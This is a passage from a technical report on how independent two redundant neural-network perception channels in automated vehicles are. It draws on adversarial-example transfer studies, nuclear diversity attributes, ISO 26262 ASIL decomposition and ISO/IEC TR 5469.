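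Adversarially training both channels can make an attack on one more likely to fool the other. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested pairs drawn from 36 architectures. Adversarially trained networks correctly classified 48% of images altered to fool ordinary networks, but only 13% of images altered to fool other adversarially trained networks. This is probably because adversarial training steers networks towards the same meaningful features, such as an animal's head and legs.

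Adversarially training only one channel might help. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architecture and found that small alterations transferred between them at most 6.4% of the time in either direction. They recommend designing for diversity of vulnerabilities. However, the ordinary version was still easy to fool by itself, and none of these experiments trained two channels with an explicit penalty for shared vulnerability. The training itself should earn no points, and any benefit should have to be shown in the transfer test.

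### Different sensing principles under attack

A pair of components with different sensing principles is better defended against adversarial examples. A printed patch changes the light that reaches a camera but hardly changes the shape that LiDAR measures. All three models in the roadside-patch experiment used the same forward-facing camera, so the experiment's high transfer rates do not apply to a camera paired with LiDAR.

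How well this defence works depends on the task. LiDAR can detect a pedestrian beside a poster, but it may be unable to read the number on an altered speed-limit sign. Attackers can also target the other sensor, and Wang, Xie and colleagues cite earlier work on deceiving or jamming cameras, LiDAR and radar. Adversarial examples also transfer between models in domains other than images. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025), an undefended network misclassified about 36% of radio signals altered to fool networks with other architectures.

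The sensing item already earns points under diverse technology, so the assessor should not award them again here. The security record can note which attacks would have to affect both sensors at once and whether anyone has tested them.

### Whether a security problem belongs in a safety score

An engineer could object that adversarial examples belong in a security assessment. Beta multiplies a failure rate, and nobody can give a stable rate for sabotage. A vehicle might run for ten years without an attack and then face the same adversarial poster at a hundred crossings in one week because somebody published the design. Adding points for resistance to attack would also let a system with good security score well despite a high rate of accidental joint failures.

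The objection is right about the arithmetic, and transfer should stay out of the beta calculation. But transfer may reveal features that both channels share and that natural inputs could disturb. A patterned coat or a torn advertisement might then accidentally cause the same failure as a deliberate attack.

There is good evidence for the first half of that reply. Networks in the mislabelled-photograph experiment used the faint patterns to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile features are closely connected to meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues also found that models switch answers at similar points when one real input changes towards another. In their digit test, a simple model switched after a distance of about 4, and the other models switched, on average, less than 1 away from that point.

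The evidence that natural inputs cause joint failures in this way is much weaker. None of these experiments counted joint failures on unaltered inputs, and several used handwritten digits. Random noise seldom has the same effect as a deliberate alteration, which suggests that natural inputs rarely contain the necessary pattern. Shared features can also help both channels give the right answer.

The reply matters less for scoring than it first appears, because a joint test on ordinary inputs already counts natural failures caused by shared features, if they are common enough to appear in the sample. A transfer test helps find the rare ones. If a striped patch fools both detectors, the developer can collect ordinary images of striped clothing, awnings and road barriers and add them to the joint test. Joint failures on those images count towards beta, weighted by how often such scenes occur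 in service.

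## Using nuclear diversity attributes as a template

Nuclear regulators have asked since the 1990s how different two digital safety systems need to be. They answered with a list of diversity attributes, which was later turned into a spreadsheet. The list covers most of the defences on the hardware checklist and could serve as a ready-made scoring sheet for learned channels.

### Why identical software worried regulators

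A reactor protection system often has four redundant divisions, each able to detect a problem and call for a shutdown. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), Preckshot explains that engineers could usually assume any shared failure in older analogue systems would come from a slow process such as corrosion. Software changed the risk because identical copies in all four divisions can fail at the same moment.

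Preckshot wrote the report, NUREG/CR-6303, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The year before, the Commission had approved a policy for digital systems that requires an applicant to consider each postulated shared failure together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse way to perform that function or a different function that compensates.

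In this method, the analyst splits the system into blocks, such as computers or data networks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment. The analyst then assumes that the same block fails in every division at once and that its outputs take the most harmful credible values. Two blocks count as identical unless the applicant can show they are diverse.

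Preckshot lists six diversity attributes and ranks the differences within each from most to least effective. In 2010 a successor report, NUREG/CR-7007, renamed two of them and split equipment diversity in two, making seven attributes with 25 ranked criteria.

| 1994 | 2010 | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different architectures |
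| Equipment | Equipment manufacturer | Different makers of fundamentally different designs | One maker's versions of the same design |
| Equipment | Logic processing equipment | Different processor architectures | Different data-flow architectures |
| Functional | Function | Different mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times |
| Human | Life cycle | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
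| Signal | Signal | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects | The same quantity sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Logic | Different algorithms and program structure | Different representations, such as programming languages |

Preckshot warns that these kinds of diversity are not independent of each other. Using a different processor, for example, also forces the developer to use a different compiler. Using a different manufacturer does not guarantee diversity, because two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board. Diversity also cannot replace physical and electrical independence, which the regulations require anyway.

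### Three strategies for having enough diversity

The 1994 report did not say how much diversity was enough. Applicants found that only human diversity could be claimed without much regulatory uncertainty, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), which is NUREG/CR-7007. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC surveyed practice in nuclear plants, aerospace, aviation, chemical processing and rail. From this it drew up three baseline strategies:

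- Strategy A pairs fundamentally different technologies. The Sizewell plant in Britain, for example, has a microprocessor-based primary protection system and an analogue secondary one.
- Strategy B pairs different approaches within one technology. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland uses ordinary processors in one system and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the designer configures, in the other.
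- Strategy C pairs different architectures within one approach, such as Pentium and PowerPC processors.

All three also require different design companies, different functions and different signals. The NRC distinguishes *intentional* diversity, which the designer chooses, from *inherent* diversity, which follows from another choice. For instance, if a designer pairs analogue with digital equipment, the two normally come from different manufacturers.

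### How the spreadsheet produces a total

Applicants who depart from the baselines can use a spreadsheet that weights each criterion within its attribute, as well as each attribute.

The criterion weights are based on the rankings in the 1994 report. In rank order, the criteria get 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 when an attribute has three, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when it has four. The report gave only the order, so the even spacing between weights is an assumption.

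The attribute weights come from how often 15 existing strategies used each attribute. About half of these strategies came from nuclear plants, and the rest came from chemical and rail applications, research findings and regulatory positions. The team left out strategies that did not rely on diversity, as well as those from aerospace and aviation, where size and weight limit the options.

Attribute weight = total uses of its criteria / (15 × number of its criteria that one design can use together)

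| Attribute | Total uses | Criteria usable together | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 15 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Signal | 39 | 3 | 0.867 |
| Logic | 44 | 4 | 0.733 |
| Life cycle | 41 | 4 | 0.683 |
| Logic processing equipment | 29 | 3 | 0.644 |
| Function | 27 | 3 | 0.600 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 15 | 4 | 0.250 |

For each attribute, the spreadsheet adds the weights of the criteria that the design meets and multiplies the sum by the attribute weight. It then adds the seven results, multiplies the total by 100 and divides by 271, the average score of the 15 strategies. A result of 1.0 therefore means average diversity, and the NRC proposes it as the pass mark.

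One of the report's examples is a typical protection system for a pressurised water reactor. It meets the top two criteria for function and for signal, and gets inherent credit for different algorithms:

0.600 × (0.500 + 0.333) + 0.867 × (0.500 + 0.333) + 0.733 × 0.400 = 1.515

This gives a score of 152, or 0.56 after dividing by 271. In the example, the licensee responds by adding an analogue backup. Two systems used as checks scored 1.07 and 1.24. One was a generic Westinghouse system for cases where the reactor fails to shut down when it should, and the other was a proposed backup actuation system.

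The totals are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. With the criteria that the report lists for its own baselines, Strategy A scores 1.40, B 1.32 and C 0.98, so C narrowly misses the pass mark even though the report presents it as adequate. Three criteria also have a usage count of 16, although there were only 15 strategies. The average had a standard deviation of 64, or 0.24 on the final scale, so a difference of a few hundredths means little.

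### What the advisory committee questioned

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, discussed a draft of the spreadsheet a year before publication. The transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (NRC, 2009), records several objections that also apply to learned channels.

John Stetkar, a member, objected to fixed attribute weights. An analysis of a plant's own likely failures might show that three attributes dealt with them best, but the spreadsheet would still apply weights averaged over other people's problems. He compared this to always turning left out of his driveway because of a hazard on the right, a habit that makes sense on his street but is irrelevant to a nuclear plant.

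Dennis Bley, another member, said the usage counts showed what people had tried but not how well it worked. Michael Waterman, who presented the work for the NRC staff, replied that experienced engineers had chosen these designs and that plants would have replaced ineffective ones. But he also said that diverse backups exist for unusual accidents and are rarely used, so the plants would have had few chances to discover that a backup did not work.

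Stetkar also found a problem in the design attribute, where the lowest-ranked criterion, different architectures, was the most widely used. In the final report, nine strategies used it, while three used each of the two criteria ranked above it. Waterman suggested that cost explained this, which is plausible. But if engineers choose criteria based on cost, then frequency of use, on which all seven attribute weights depend, is a poor measure of effectiveness.

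Charles Brown, also a member, worried that inherent credit could count the same benefit twice. Myron Hecht, a consultant to the subcommittee, gave the example closest to machine learning, in which two versions of a program use different programming languages but read the same parameter database. Using different languages raises the score, but a wrong value in the database affects both versions.

Others were more favourable. John Sieber, a member, thought the staff could not reach a conclusion without numbers and considered the tool an advance. Ted Quinn, speaking for the Diablo Canyon plant, said the plant expected to use the report. Richard Wood of Oak Ridge called the spreadsheet a comparative tool, not an absolute measure of diversity. Waterman conceded that the weighting was "subjectivity hidden underneath quantification".

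The final report kept the fixed weights but changed how one of them was calculated. Waterman had told the subcommittee that a design could meet only one of the four manufacturer criteria, which would have made that attribute's weight 15/15, or 1.000. The published version also divides by four, giving 0.250. The low manufacturer weight therefore results from the counting rule and is not evidence that changing the manufacturer has little effect.

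### What reviewers accept now

NRC reviewers now use Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19, issued in May 2024. Under it, diversity within a system is a sufficient answer to a shared defect if each diverse part can perform the safety function alone and the defect would not affect them all. Otherwise, the applicant can show that a separate diverse system or the operators would handle the failure, or can make a risk-informed case. The guidance sets no minimum diversity score. A spreadsheet total can support an application, but the applicant still has to explain why the particular differences protect against the failures in question.

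### Applying the attributes to two networks

The table takes two neural-network channels that can each brake a car.

| Attribute | What would count as a difference | What would show it | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Camera and radar, or camera and LiDAR | Inputs traced back to the sensors, and joint misses on the same scenes | Yes |
| Function | One channel looks for pedestrians, the other for any obstacle in the car's path | Separate requirements, and replays of each channel's failures on the other | Yes |
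| Design | A learned channel and a conventional program, or two kinds of network | For a conventional program, its coverage of the network's failures; for two networks, their error correlation ρ | Partly |
| Logic | Different training objectives, or single images and image sequences | Error correlation ρ, since reading the code is not enough | Partly |
| Life cycle | Different people interpret the requirements, write the labelling rules and write the code | Development records and a comparison of labels | Partly |
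| Logic processing equipment | Different chips or number formats | The same network run on both, with differing outputs counted | For the platform only |
| Equipment manufacturer | Different suppliers of the computers or the models | For models, a record of pretrained weights and data sources | For the platform only |

Signal diversity carries over best because it changes the information that each channel receives. Preckshot recommends it for accidents that distort the readings of the sensors meant to detect them, and low sun similarly distorts a camera's image. The 1994 ranking is also consistent with measurements on vehicles, where LiDAR detected more of what a camera missed than a neighbouring camera did.

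Function diversity gives each channel a different decision to make. A network that detects pedestrians may fail to recognise someone carrying a large box, but a channel that only has to detect an obstacle doesn't need to identify it. Different response times also count as function diversity. One channel might brake for a sudden obstacle, and the other for one that it has tracked for a second.

Functional diversity requires a real difference in function. Relay engineers once claimed that circuits that trip when they gain power were diverse from circuits that trip when they lose it. Preckshot notes that in software a single "not" instruction can create the same difference. Similarly, training one network to report "pedestrian" and another to report "no pedestrian" reverses the output but leaves the task as hard as before, so it should earn no diversity credit.

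Design diversity transfers well when one channel is a conventional program that covers most of the network's failures. The ranking gives little guidance when both channels are networks, because the benefit of a different architecture varies widely from pair to pair.

Logic is harder to assess, because engineers can read a conventional program's algorithm, but a network's behaviour depends on millions of trained weights. Different code doesn't guarantee that two networks have different blind spots, and training on different data can produce different blind spots even when the code is identical. The lower-ranked logic criteria, such as a different operating system or programming language, protect against ordinary software faults and belong in the platform score.

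For life cycle, the 1994 report ranks different companies first and different management teams second, because managers control resources and working culture. For networks, who wrote the labelling rules matters more. Preckshot also warns that an inexperienced organisation may provide diversity along with many basic errors. A weak second detector may likewise fail on different images but also miss many that the first one finds.

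Manufacturer diversity is the attribute that transfers least well to learned components. Two companies can fine-tune the same pretrained network and sell the results under different names, much like the relabelled circuit boards. Even when companies build their models separately, the errors often overlap. Using a different manufacturer's chip can protect against a processor fault, but not against the network's own errors, because the same weights produce nearly the same output on either chip.

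### Where training data belongs

None of the 25 criteria mentions data. In a learned channel, the training data fills roles that a conventional project divides among several stages. The labels act as part of the specification because they define what counts as a pedestrian. The images largely determine the function the network learns, which falls under design and logic. Collecting and labeling the images is part of the life cycle.

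A shared dataset can therefore undermine claims under three attributes, as in Hecht's example of the shared parameter database. Conversely, a developer could overcount a separate dataset by claiming it three times, as a different approach (0.333), a different algorithm (0.293) and the work of different people (0.137). This single change would then add 0.28 to the final score.

The simplest remedy is to give data its own row, where the assessor records the sources, the conditions covered and who labelled the images. The row carries no points because differences in data already count in the measured correlation and under the life cycle attribute.

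### A total that ranks two pairs the wrong way round

Suppose a company trains one pedestrian detector. One contractor runs it on an ordinary processor and another builds it into an FPGA. Both copies read the same camera and will miss the same pedestrians. In the spreadsheet, the pair gets credit for a different approach, manufacturer, processor, company and runtime environment. Even with no credit for algorithms, function or signal, it scores about 0.7, higher than the 0.56 for the reactor protection system.

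Now take two networks from one supplier on identical computers. One looks for pedestrians in camera images, and the other looks for any solid obstacle in LiDAR data. They earn credit for different signals, purposes and algorithms:

0.867 × 0.500 + 0.600 × 0.333 + 0.733 × 0.400 = 0.93

The scaled score is 0.34, about half that of the identical networks. The second pair is more exposed to a shared processor fault but much less likely to miss the same pedestrian.

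The NRC does tell users to justify each criterion against the failures they have postulated, and a reviewer who did so would reject the identical networks. But the total hides the problem because, as in the adapted Humphreys table with its Input Similarity item, adding the attributes lets strong hardware differences offset the lack of any difference in the learned function.

### Tracing shared defects to shared work

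BAHAMAS, a later method from Idaho National Laboratory, treats a software defect as the result of an uncorrected human error during development. If two channels share a development step, an error in that step can affect both.

This suits labelling and data preparation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a set of labelling rules leaves out people on scooters, and that reviewers catch 80% of such omissions. The chance that the omission survives is then

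0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02

If both teams use these rules, there is a 2% chance that both networks learn from labels with the same gap. If each team writes and reviews its own rules, and the teams make mistakes independently, the chance is 0.02², or 0.04%. The true figure is probably higher, since separate teams often misread a requirement in the same way.

The result is the probability that a shared defect exists, not the probability of a joint failure. To estimate the probability of a joint failure, the assessor also needs to know how often the vehicle meets people on scooters and how often each network then misses them. The calculation also doesn't cover images that are hard for any network. The calculation is most useful before the networks exist, when a developer is deciding which steps to duplicate.

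### Assuming the joint failure

The block analysis in the 1994 report is easier to transfer than the spreadsheet because it needs no score or failure probability. The analyst assumes both detectors report an empty road while a pedestrian is standing in it, then asks what else would prevent a collision.

If a radar brake works without either detector, the analyst checks whether it can stop the car in time from the car's top speed. If it can do so only from 30 km/h, the developer could lower the car's maximum speed wherever pedestrians are likely or add another way of detecting them. Preckshot limits radiation to a tenth of the permitted dose for events expected during a plant's life, and to the full dose for rare accidents. A vehicle developer could likewise demand more protection at an ordinary pedestrian crossing than on a fenced motorway.

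## Splitting a safety requirement between two neural networks under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 lets a developer split one demanding safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower safety integrity level, without calculating a beta factor. This is called *ASIL decomposition*. It is tempting to developers of neural networks because the higher levels call for activities, such as exhaustive review of a program's internal logic, that Morikawa and Matsubara consider difficult for trained models.

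Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A (lowest) to D (highest), and anything below A needs only ordinary quality management (QM). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily someone could prevent it. The rating table that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces gives a D only when all three factors are in their worst class, and a C when any one of them is a single class better. Failing to brake for a pedestrian would probably rate a D in a driverless taxi, because the collision can kill, the taxi meets pedestrians constantly, and there is no driver to brake instead.

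### How the split works

The first edition of Part 9, ISO (2011), allows three ways to split an ASIL D requirement:

- B(D) and B(D)
- C(D) and A(D)
- D(D) and QM(D)

The letter in brackets is the original level. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels add up to the original one. A developer can split a requirement more than once, so in principle four elements at A(D) could share a D requirement.

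Each element must meet the original requirement by itself. One network for daytime and another for night would not qualify, because each would meet the requirement only part of the time. The elements must also be sufficiently independent; otherwise, both keep the original safety level. ISO adds that duplicating software is generally not enough, which rules out two copies of the same network.

The developer must consider each requirement separately. If either network can trigger the brakes, both must miss a pedestrian before the taxi hits her, so the networks are redundant for the requirement to brake. They are not redundant for the requirement to avoid unnecessary emergency stops, because a false detection by either network causes one. If the developer rated unnecessary stops at ASIL C, both networks would have to meet C for that requirement, and much of the saving from B(D) and B(D) would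 disappear. Requiring both networks to agree before braking would make them redundant for avoiding unnecessary stops, but either network could then prevent braking by missing a pedestrian.

Engineers often ask how to break an ASIL D goal into ASIL B elements. In a 2012 paper quoted in FS Micro's *Article #299*, a functional safety blog post, Ward and Crozier reply that nobody can validly assemble an element from lower-level parts without first considering whether the redundant parts are independent.

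### What stays at the original level

Decomposition does not relax the targets for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than one violation of the safety goal per 100 million hours of operation. FS Micro's *Article #56* gives the extreme case of a microcontroller at QM(D), which has no safety requirements for systematic failures but must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures.

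According to Omnex's training course *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019), a team can develop a B(D) element as ASIL B, but the confirmation measures, which are independent checks on the safety work, must match the safety goal's original level, ASIL D.

Decomposition generally does not apply to the part that selects or switches between channels. The program that combines the two networks' outputs therefore stays at ASIL D. If switching an element off cannot prevent the hazard, the developer must also show that the redundant elements are available often enough. Braking is one such case, because a detector that is switched off cannot detect pedestrians.

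The current edition, ISO (2018), does not address nominal performance, or how well a system works when nothing is faulty. If a network misses a wheelchair user with no defect in its code or computer, that failure falls mainly under ISO 21448. ISO marked the 2018 edition for revision in July 2024, and its successor is listed as a working draft.

### What the dependent failure analysis asks

A developer who claims independence must support the claim with a *dependent failure analysis* (DFA). The analysis looks for common-cause failures and for *cascading failures*, in which the failure of one element makes another fail. *DFA failure initiators*, from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, is a working checklist for this analysis. The first two columns of the table below summarise the checklist, and the third applies it to two networks.

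| Kind of coupling | Examples on the checklist | Example with two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Libraries, operating system, memory | Both networks run on the same software library |
| Communication | Lost, delayed or corrupted messages | A delayed message from one network holds up the other |
| Shared information inputs | One program passes a sensor reading to two functions | Both networks get images from one camera driver |
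| Unintended impact | One element overwrites another's memory or uses up its processor time | A large network starves a smaller one on the same chip |
| Development | Same people, tools or social and cultural context | One team writes the labelling rules for both |

The checklist has no entry for training data, pretrained weights or the scene. Under its instructions, analysts should add causes where necessary, so they can easily fill the gap. But an analyst who uses only the printed entries could approve two networks trained on the same images.

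*Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) addresses a related gap. It applies decomposition to the whole chain from sensors to driving decisions and proposes ways to extend the dependent failure analysis to the performance shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers. Two learned channels need this extension because their most likely joint failure involves no fault in the usual sense.

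### Following the analysis through a braking function

Suppose the taxi has an ASIL D requirement to brake for any pedestrian in its path. The developer assigns the requirement to two networks from different suppliers, each at ASIL B(D), and either can trigger the brakes. In one design, both networks use the same camera, while in a second design, one network uses a camera and the other uses LiDAR.

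The platform is the easiest part. Separate computers and power supplies remove most of the coupling. If the networks share a chip, the developer must show that neither can overwrite the other's memory or use up its processor time. Engineers have established methods for this, so a shared chip can pass as well as separate computers.

The single-camera design fails because both networks share a sensor. A frozen image would reach both, so the camera and its software driver must stay at ASIL D. The developer could split the requirement between the networks alone, but low sun would still obscure the image they both receive, however carefully the system was developed. The camera–LiDAR design passes for faults in one sensor, although a distant or half-hidden pedestrian is hard to detect with either.

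The analyst needs to know how people labelled the training data. If they labelled the LiDAR recordings by looking at the matching camera images, a pedestrian they overlooked in a dark image is missing from both sets of labels, even though the sensors differ. The developer can check for this by having other people label a sample directly from the LiDAR data and comparing the results.

The task definition is harder to separate because decomposition requires both networks to meet the same requirement, so any omission in it affects both. A LiDAR network that reports any sizeable obstacle in the taxi's path can meet the braking requirement without recognising a pedestrian, but it may also cause more unnecessary stops.

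Even if the camera–LiDAR design passes all these checks, both networks may still fail on the same scenes, so the independence claim must be judged by testing them together. Suppose the camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the LiDAR network misses 30% of those, and the taxi must brake for one pedestrian an hour. Both networks then miss the same pedestrian about once in 3,300 hours, a rate 30,000 times the hardware target. ISO's decomposition rules give no numerical threshold for "sufficiently independent", so a developer could complete the paperwork without calculating this rate.

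### Whether two B-level networks make a D-level function

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* presents decomposition as a way to build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Its example is an ASIL D function built from two ASIL B components, provided the components have "proper independence and redundancy".

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, make a similar proposal for driverless freight trains. They conclude that a single learned detector cannot reach the hazard rates for SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety integrity levels. They recommend two statistically independent channels and a voter that reports an obstacle if either channel does. They also suggest two differently trained networks as an alternative, but this is much weaker unless tests show that the networks fail independently. According to *Does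 Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, developers cannot assume that they do.

A more recent proposal puts the redundancy inside one large model. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) give each sensor its own encoder, the part of a network that turns raw data into internal features. They argue that this separation parallels the ISO 26262 requirement for freedom from common-cause failures. But the model then combines the features in a shared representation, which shared decoders turn into driving outputs. The implementation they describe even converts the LiDAR data into a depth image and combines it with the camera image before one transformer processes both. An error in that transformer affects both sensing paths, so the design could tolerate a failed sensor without providing two independent elements.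 The paper presents a concept without experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work.

Morikawa and Matsubara call for three networks with different models, data and teams, but they say that each network may still need measures against systematic failures at the original ASIL. They also leave open whether redundancy reduces a network's error rate as it does for hardware. In their rough comparison of cost and difficulty, where lower is better, redundant networks scored 11, the worst of five approaches.

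A separate safety monitor scored 7. In this approach, the monitor keeps the full original level, D(D), and the other component is rated QM(D). This fits ISO's advice to give the safety mechanism the higher level because it is usually smaller and simpler. However, the monitor must meet the original requirement on its own. A radar brake that detects only 60% of the pedestrians in danger does not, so the developer would have to improve it or restrict where the taxi drives.

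*Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay, 2024) proposes a different kind of redundancy, which adds several error detectors to one network and lets them vote. Each detector uses a different method to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Suppose three independent detectors each miss 10% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flag 1% of familiar ones.

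| Voting rule | Unfamiliar inputs missed | Familiar inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector raises the alarm | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least two detectors must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |

These detectors are unlikely to be independent, because they use the internal signals or outputs of the same network. Pitale and colleagues ran no experiments and left a detailed study of diversity to future work. Their proposal may help detect when one channel reaches its limits, but it does not split an ASIL requirement between two networks.

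The case against decomposition starts from what an ASIL measures, which *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes as the degree of rigour required, such as the testing techniques and documentation. Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011) calls decomposition a qualitative concept that deals more with systematic issues than with random errors. On this reading, an ASIL B rating describes how carefully a team worked and doesn't measure how many pedestrians its network misses.

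In the earlier worked example, the pair of detectors with the same hard inputs misses one pedestrian in 400, and the pair with different hard inputs misses one in a million. Yet teams could develop all four networks with the same ASIL B rigour and label each one B(D).

A conventional program can, at least in principle, be correct for every input in its specification. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a learned component can give wrong outputs even when its design and implementation are perfect. More rigour will probably find some of these errors, but it cannot show that two networks make different ones. ISO 26262 allows developers to split requirements for conventional software, even though an ASIL does not give an error rate there either, but this does not by itself justify splitting a requirement between two networks.

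An assessor should give no points for the decomposed ASILs themselves. Decomposition can still reduce the development work on the ordinary software around each network, if that software is independent. For the networks, the assessor needs the joint failure probability as well as evidence of careful development, including the AI-specific activities that ISO/PAS 8800 adds.

### Separate perception channels in industry

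Automotive SPIN noted in 2011 that cars have traditionally had little redundancy because of its cost, but automated vehicles increasingly have several complete driving channels. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes two industrial designs. Mobileye's "True Redundancy" has one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and LiDAR. The channels do not exchange sensor data, and each builds its own model of the surroundings. BMW's design has three channels.

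Mobileye's separation addresses the sensor questions in a dependent failure analysis well. It also makes joint testing easier, because engineers can compare two complete models of the same scene. But engineers cannot tell from separate construction how often both channels miss the same object, as Cao and colleagues' camera and LiDAR counts illustrate.

Fu and colleagues looked for evidence that different channels can compensate for each other. They first examined more than 2,500 reports from 2021 in which automated test vehicles in California handed over control or had it taken from them. Performance limitations caused five times as many of these events as system faults. This supports looking beyond faults, although companies describe the causes in varying detail.

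The team then ran three driving systems in a simulator, one after another, through the same eleven scenarios. A script drove the car, so every system was tested in the same traffic. The team found 42 errors: nine by Baidu Apollo, nine by Autoware.Auto and 24 by openpilot. In one scenario, Apollo detected a cyclist only after he had crossed the car's path, whereas Autoware tracked him from the moment he reached the junction. Both systems relied on LiDAR to detect objects, so this difference did not require a second kind of sensor.

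These results show that one channel can work where another fails, but not how often. All the scenarios had clear weather and good light, the three systems were built for different kinds of driving, and Fu and colleagues did not report how many objects more than one system missed. An assessor therefore cannot calculate a beta from them.

The paper's proposed design, Daruma, compares channels while the car drives. It checks each channel's planned path against every channel's model of the surroundings, so three channels need nine checks. Suppose two channels plan to drive on while the third plans to stop for a child. A majority vote would keep the car moving, but Daruma can detect that the first two channels' paths lead towards the child in the third channel's model. It then selects the channel with the best overall safety score.

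Fu and colleagues had not yet tested Daruma in simulation or on the road. They accept that every channel will share some weaknesses, and if all three channels miss a child, all nine checks will show a clear road. The component that chooses between channels would also normally have to keep the original ASIL, although its task is much harder than a simple voter's.

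## What ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and UL 4600 ask for

ISO 26262 requires redundant elements to be sufficiently independent but sets no numerical threshold. Three newer documents deal directly with AI or autonomous vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists ways to make learned components diverse but does not specify how much diversity is enough. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 leave the applicant to argue that a particular vehicle is safe.

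### How TR 5469 classifies a learned component

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was published in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information and sets no requirements. According to Egawa and Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022), the committee worked with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508.

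The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has the same text. Its example of a classification scheme grades each use of AI on two scales. The usage level describes the AI's role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A detector that triggers the brakes |
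| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network that checks a brake sensor for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that helps write the braking program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that makes emergency braking rarer |
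| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A voice assistant |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI technology by whether suitable safety methods exist. Developers can handle Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II also needs other methods, such as additional verification and validation. No adequate methods were known for Class III when the report was published.

Two pedestrian detectors that can each trigger the brakes are at level A1. In a similar automotive example, TR 5469 puts a camera network in Class II. One component can span several classes. The software libraries that run a network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III, which resembles the split between platform and learned function. Neither the level nor the class depends on the number of channels, so adding a second network doesn't improve the class of the first.

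### Supervision, redundancy and diversity

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safe system around a learned component:

- a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem
- a supervisor that keeps the component's outputs within safe limits
- several learned components whose outputs a voter combines

Egawa and Mariani's slides on the 2022 draft present redundancy as the option when neither a backup nor safe limits are available. The published text does not rank the three solutions. According to a note, they can coexist or be alternatives, and one of them is sufficient. An applicant can therefore choose two networks and a voter without first explaining why a simple guard would not work. The draft's ranking was better, for the reasons Bloomfield and Rushby give for preferring a guard.

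The monitor for a backup can be a learned component, in which case the developer has to consider how independent it is of the main component. One suggestion is to train a smaller network on the main network's outputs and use it, together with labelled data, to predict how reliable those outputs are. This is risky in a redundant design because the smaller network can also learn the main network's mistakes, so both may classify a road as empty with high confidence when there is a wheelchair user in it.

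Supervision has a different drawback. If the limits are too tight, the learned component can do little more than imitate the limiter, and there is no reason to have it. The limits must also allow for delay. A car cannot stop instantly, so the supervisor has to act before the car leaves its safe range.

For redundancy, TR 5469 describes training several models independently so that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". This is a reasonable aim, but Eckhardt and Lee's model and Nagao and Machida's tests are reasons not to assume that independent training achieves it.

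The report then recommends combining redundancy with diversity and lists eight kinds of difference, including different teams, training data and sensors. Annex A, which applies the software techniques in IEC 61508-3 to AI, adds that developers should consider differences in training data as well as in algorithms. It also describes common-cause analysis of diverse software as appropriate for AI at system level. An assessor who works to IEC 61508 therefore has grounds to ask for a common-cause analysis of two networks, even though the beta-factor method in Annex D of Part 6 covers only hardware.

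The clause on redundancy assigns no points and gives no beta factor. Annex B comes closest to asking for a threshold. Its automotive example lists diversity among the properties a developer should consider and raises the question of how to ensure there is enough of it, but doesn't answer it. The detailed analysis that follows covers a different property, how to specify the task and the data. For instance, it suggests that two people label each image and a third relabel a random 10%.

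### What a simulation can show about joint failures

Under TR 5469, an applicant who relies on redundancy can argue that the networks are free from common-cause failures. The argument should rest on verification and validation, and simulation should show that the networks have no such failures.

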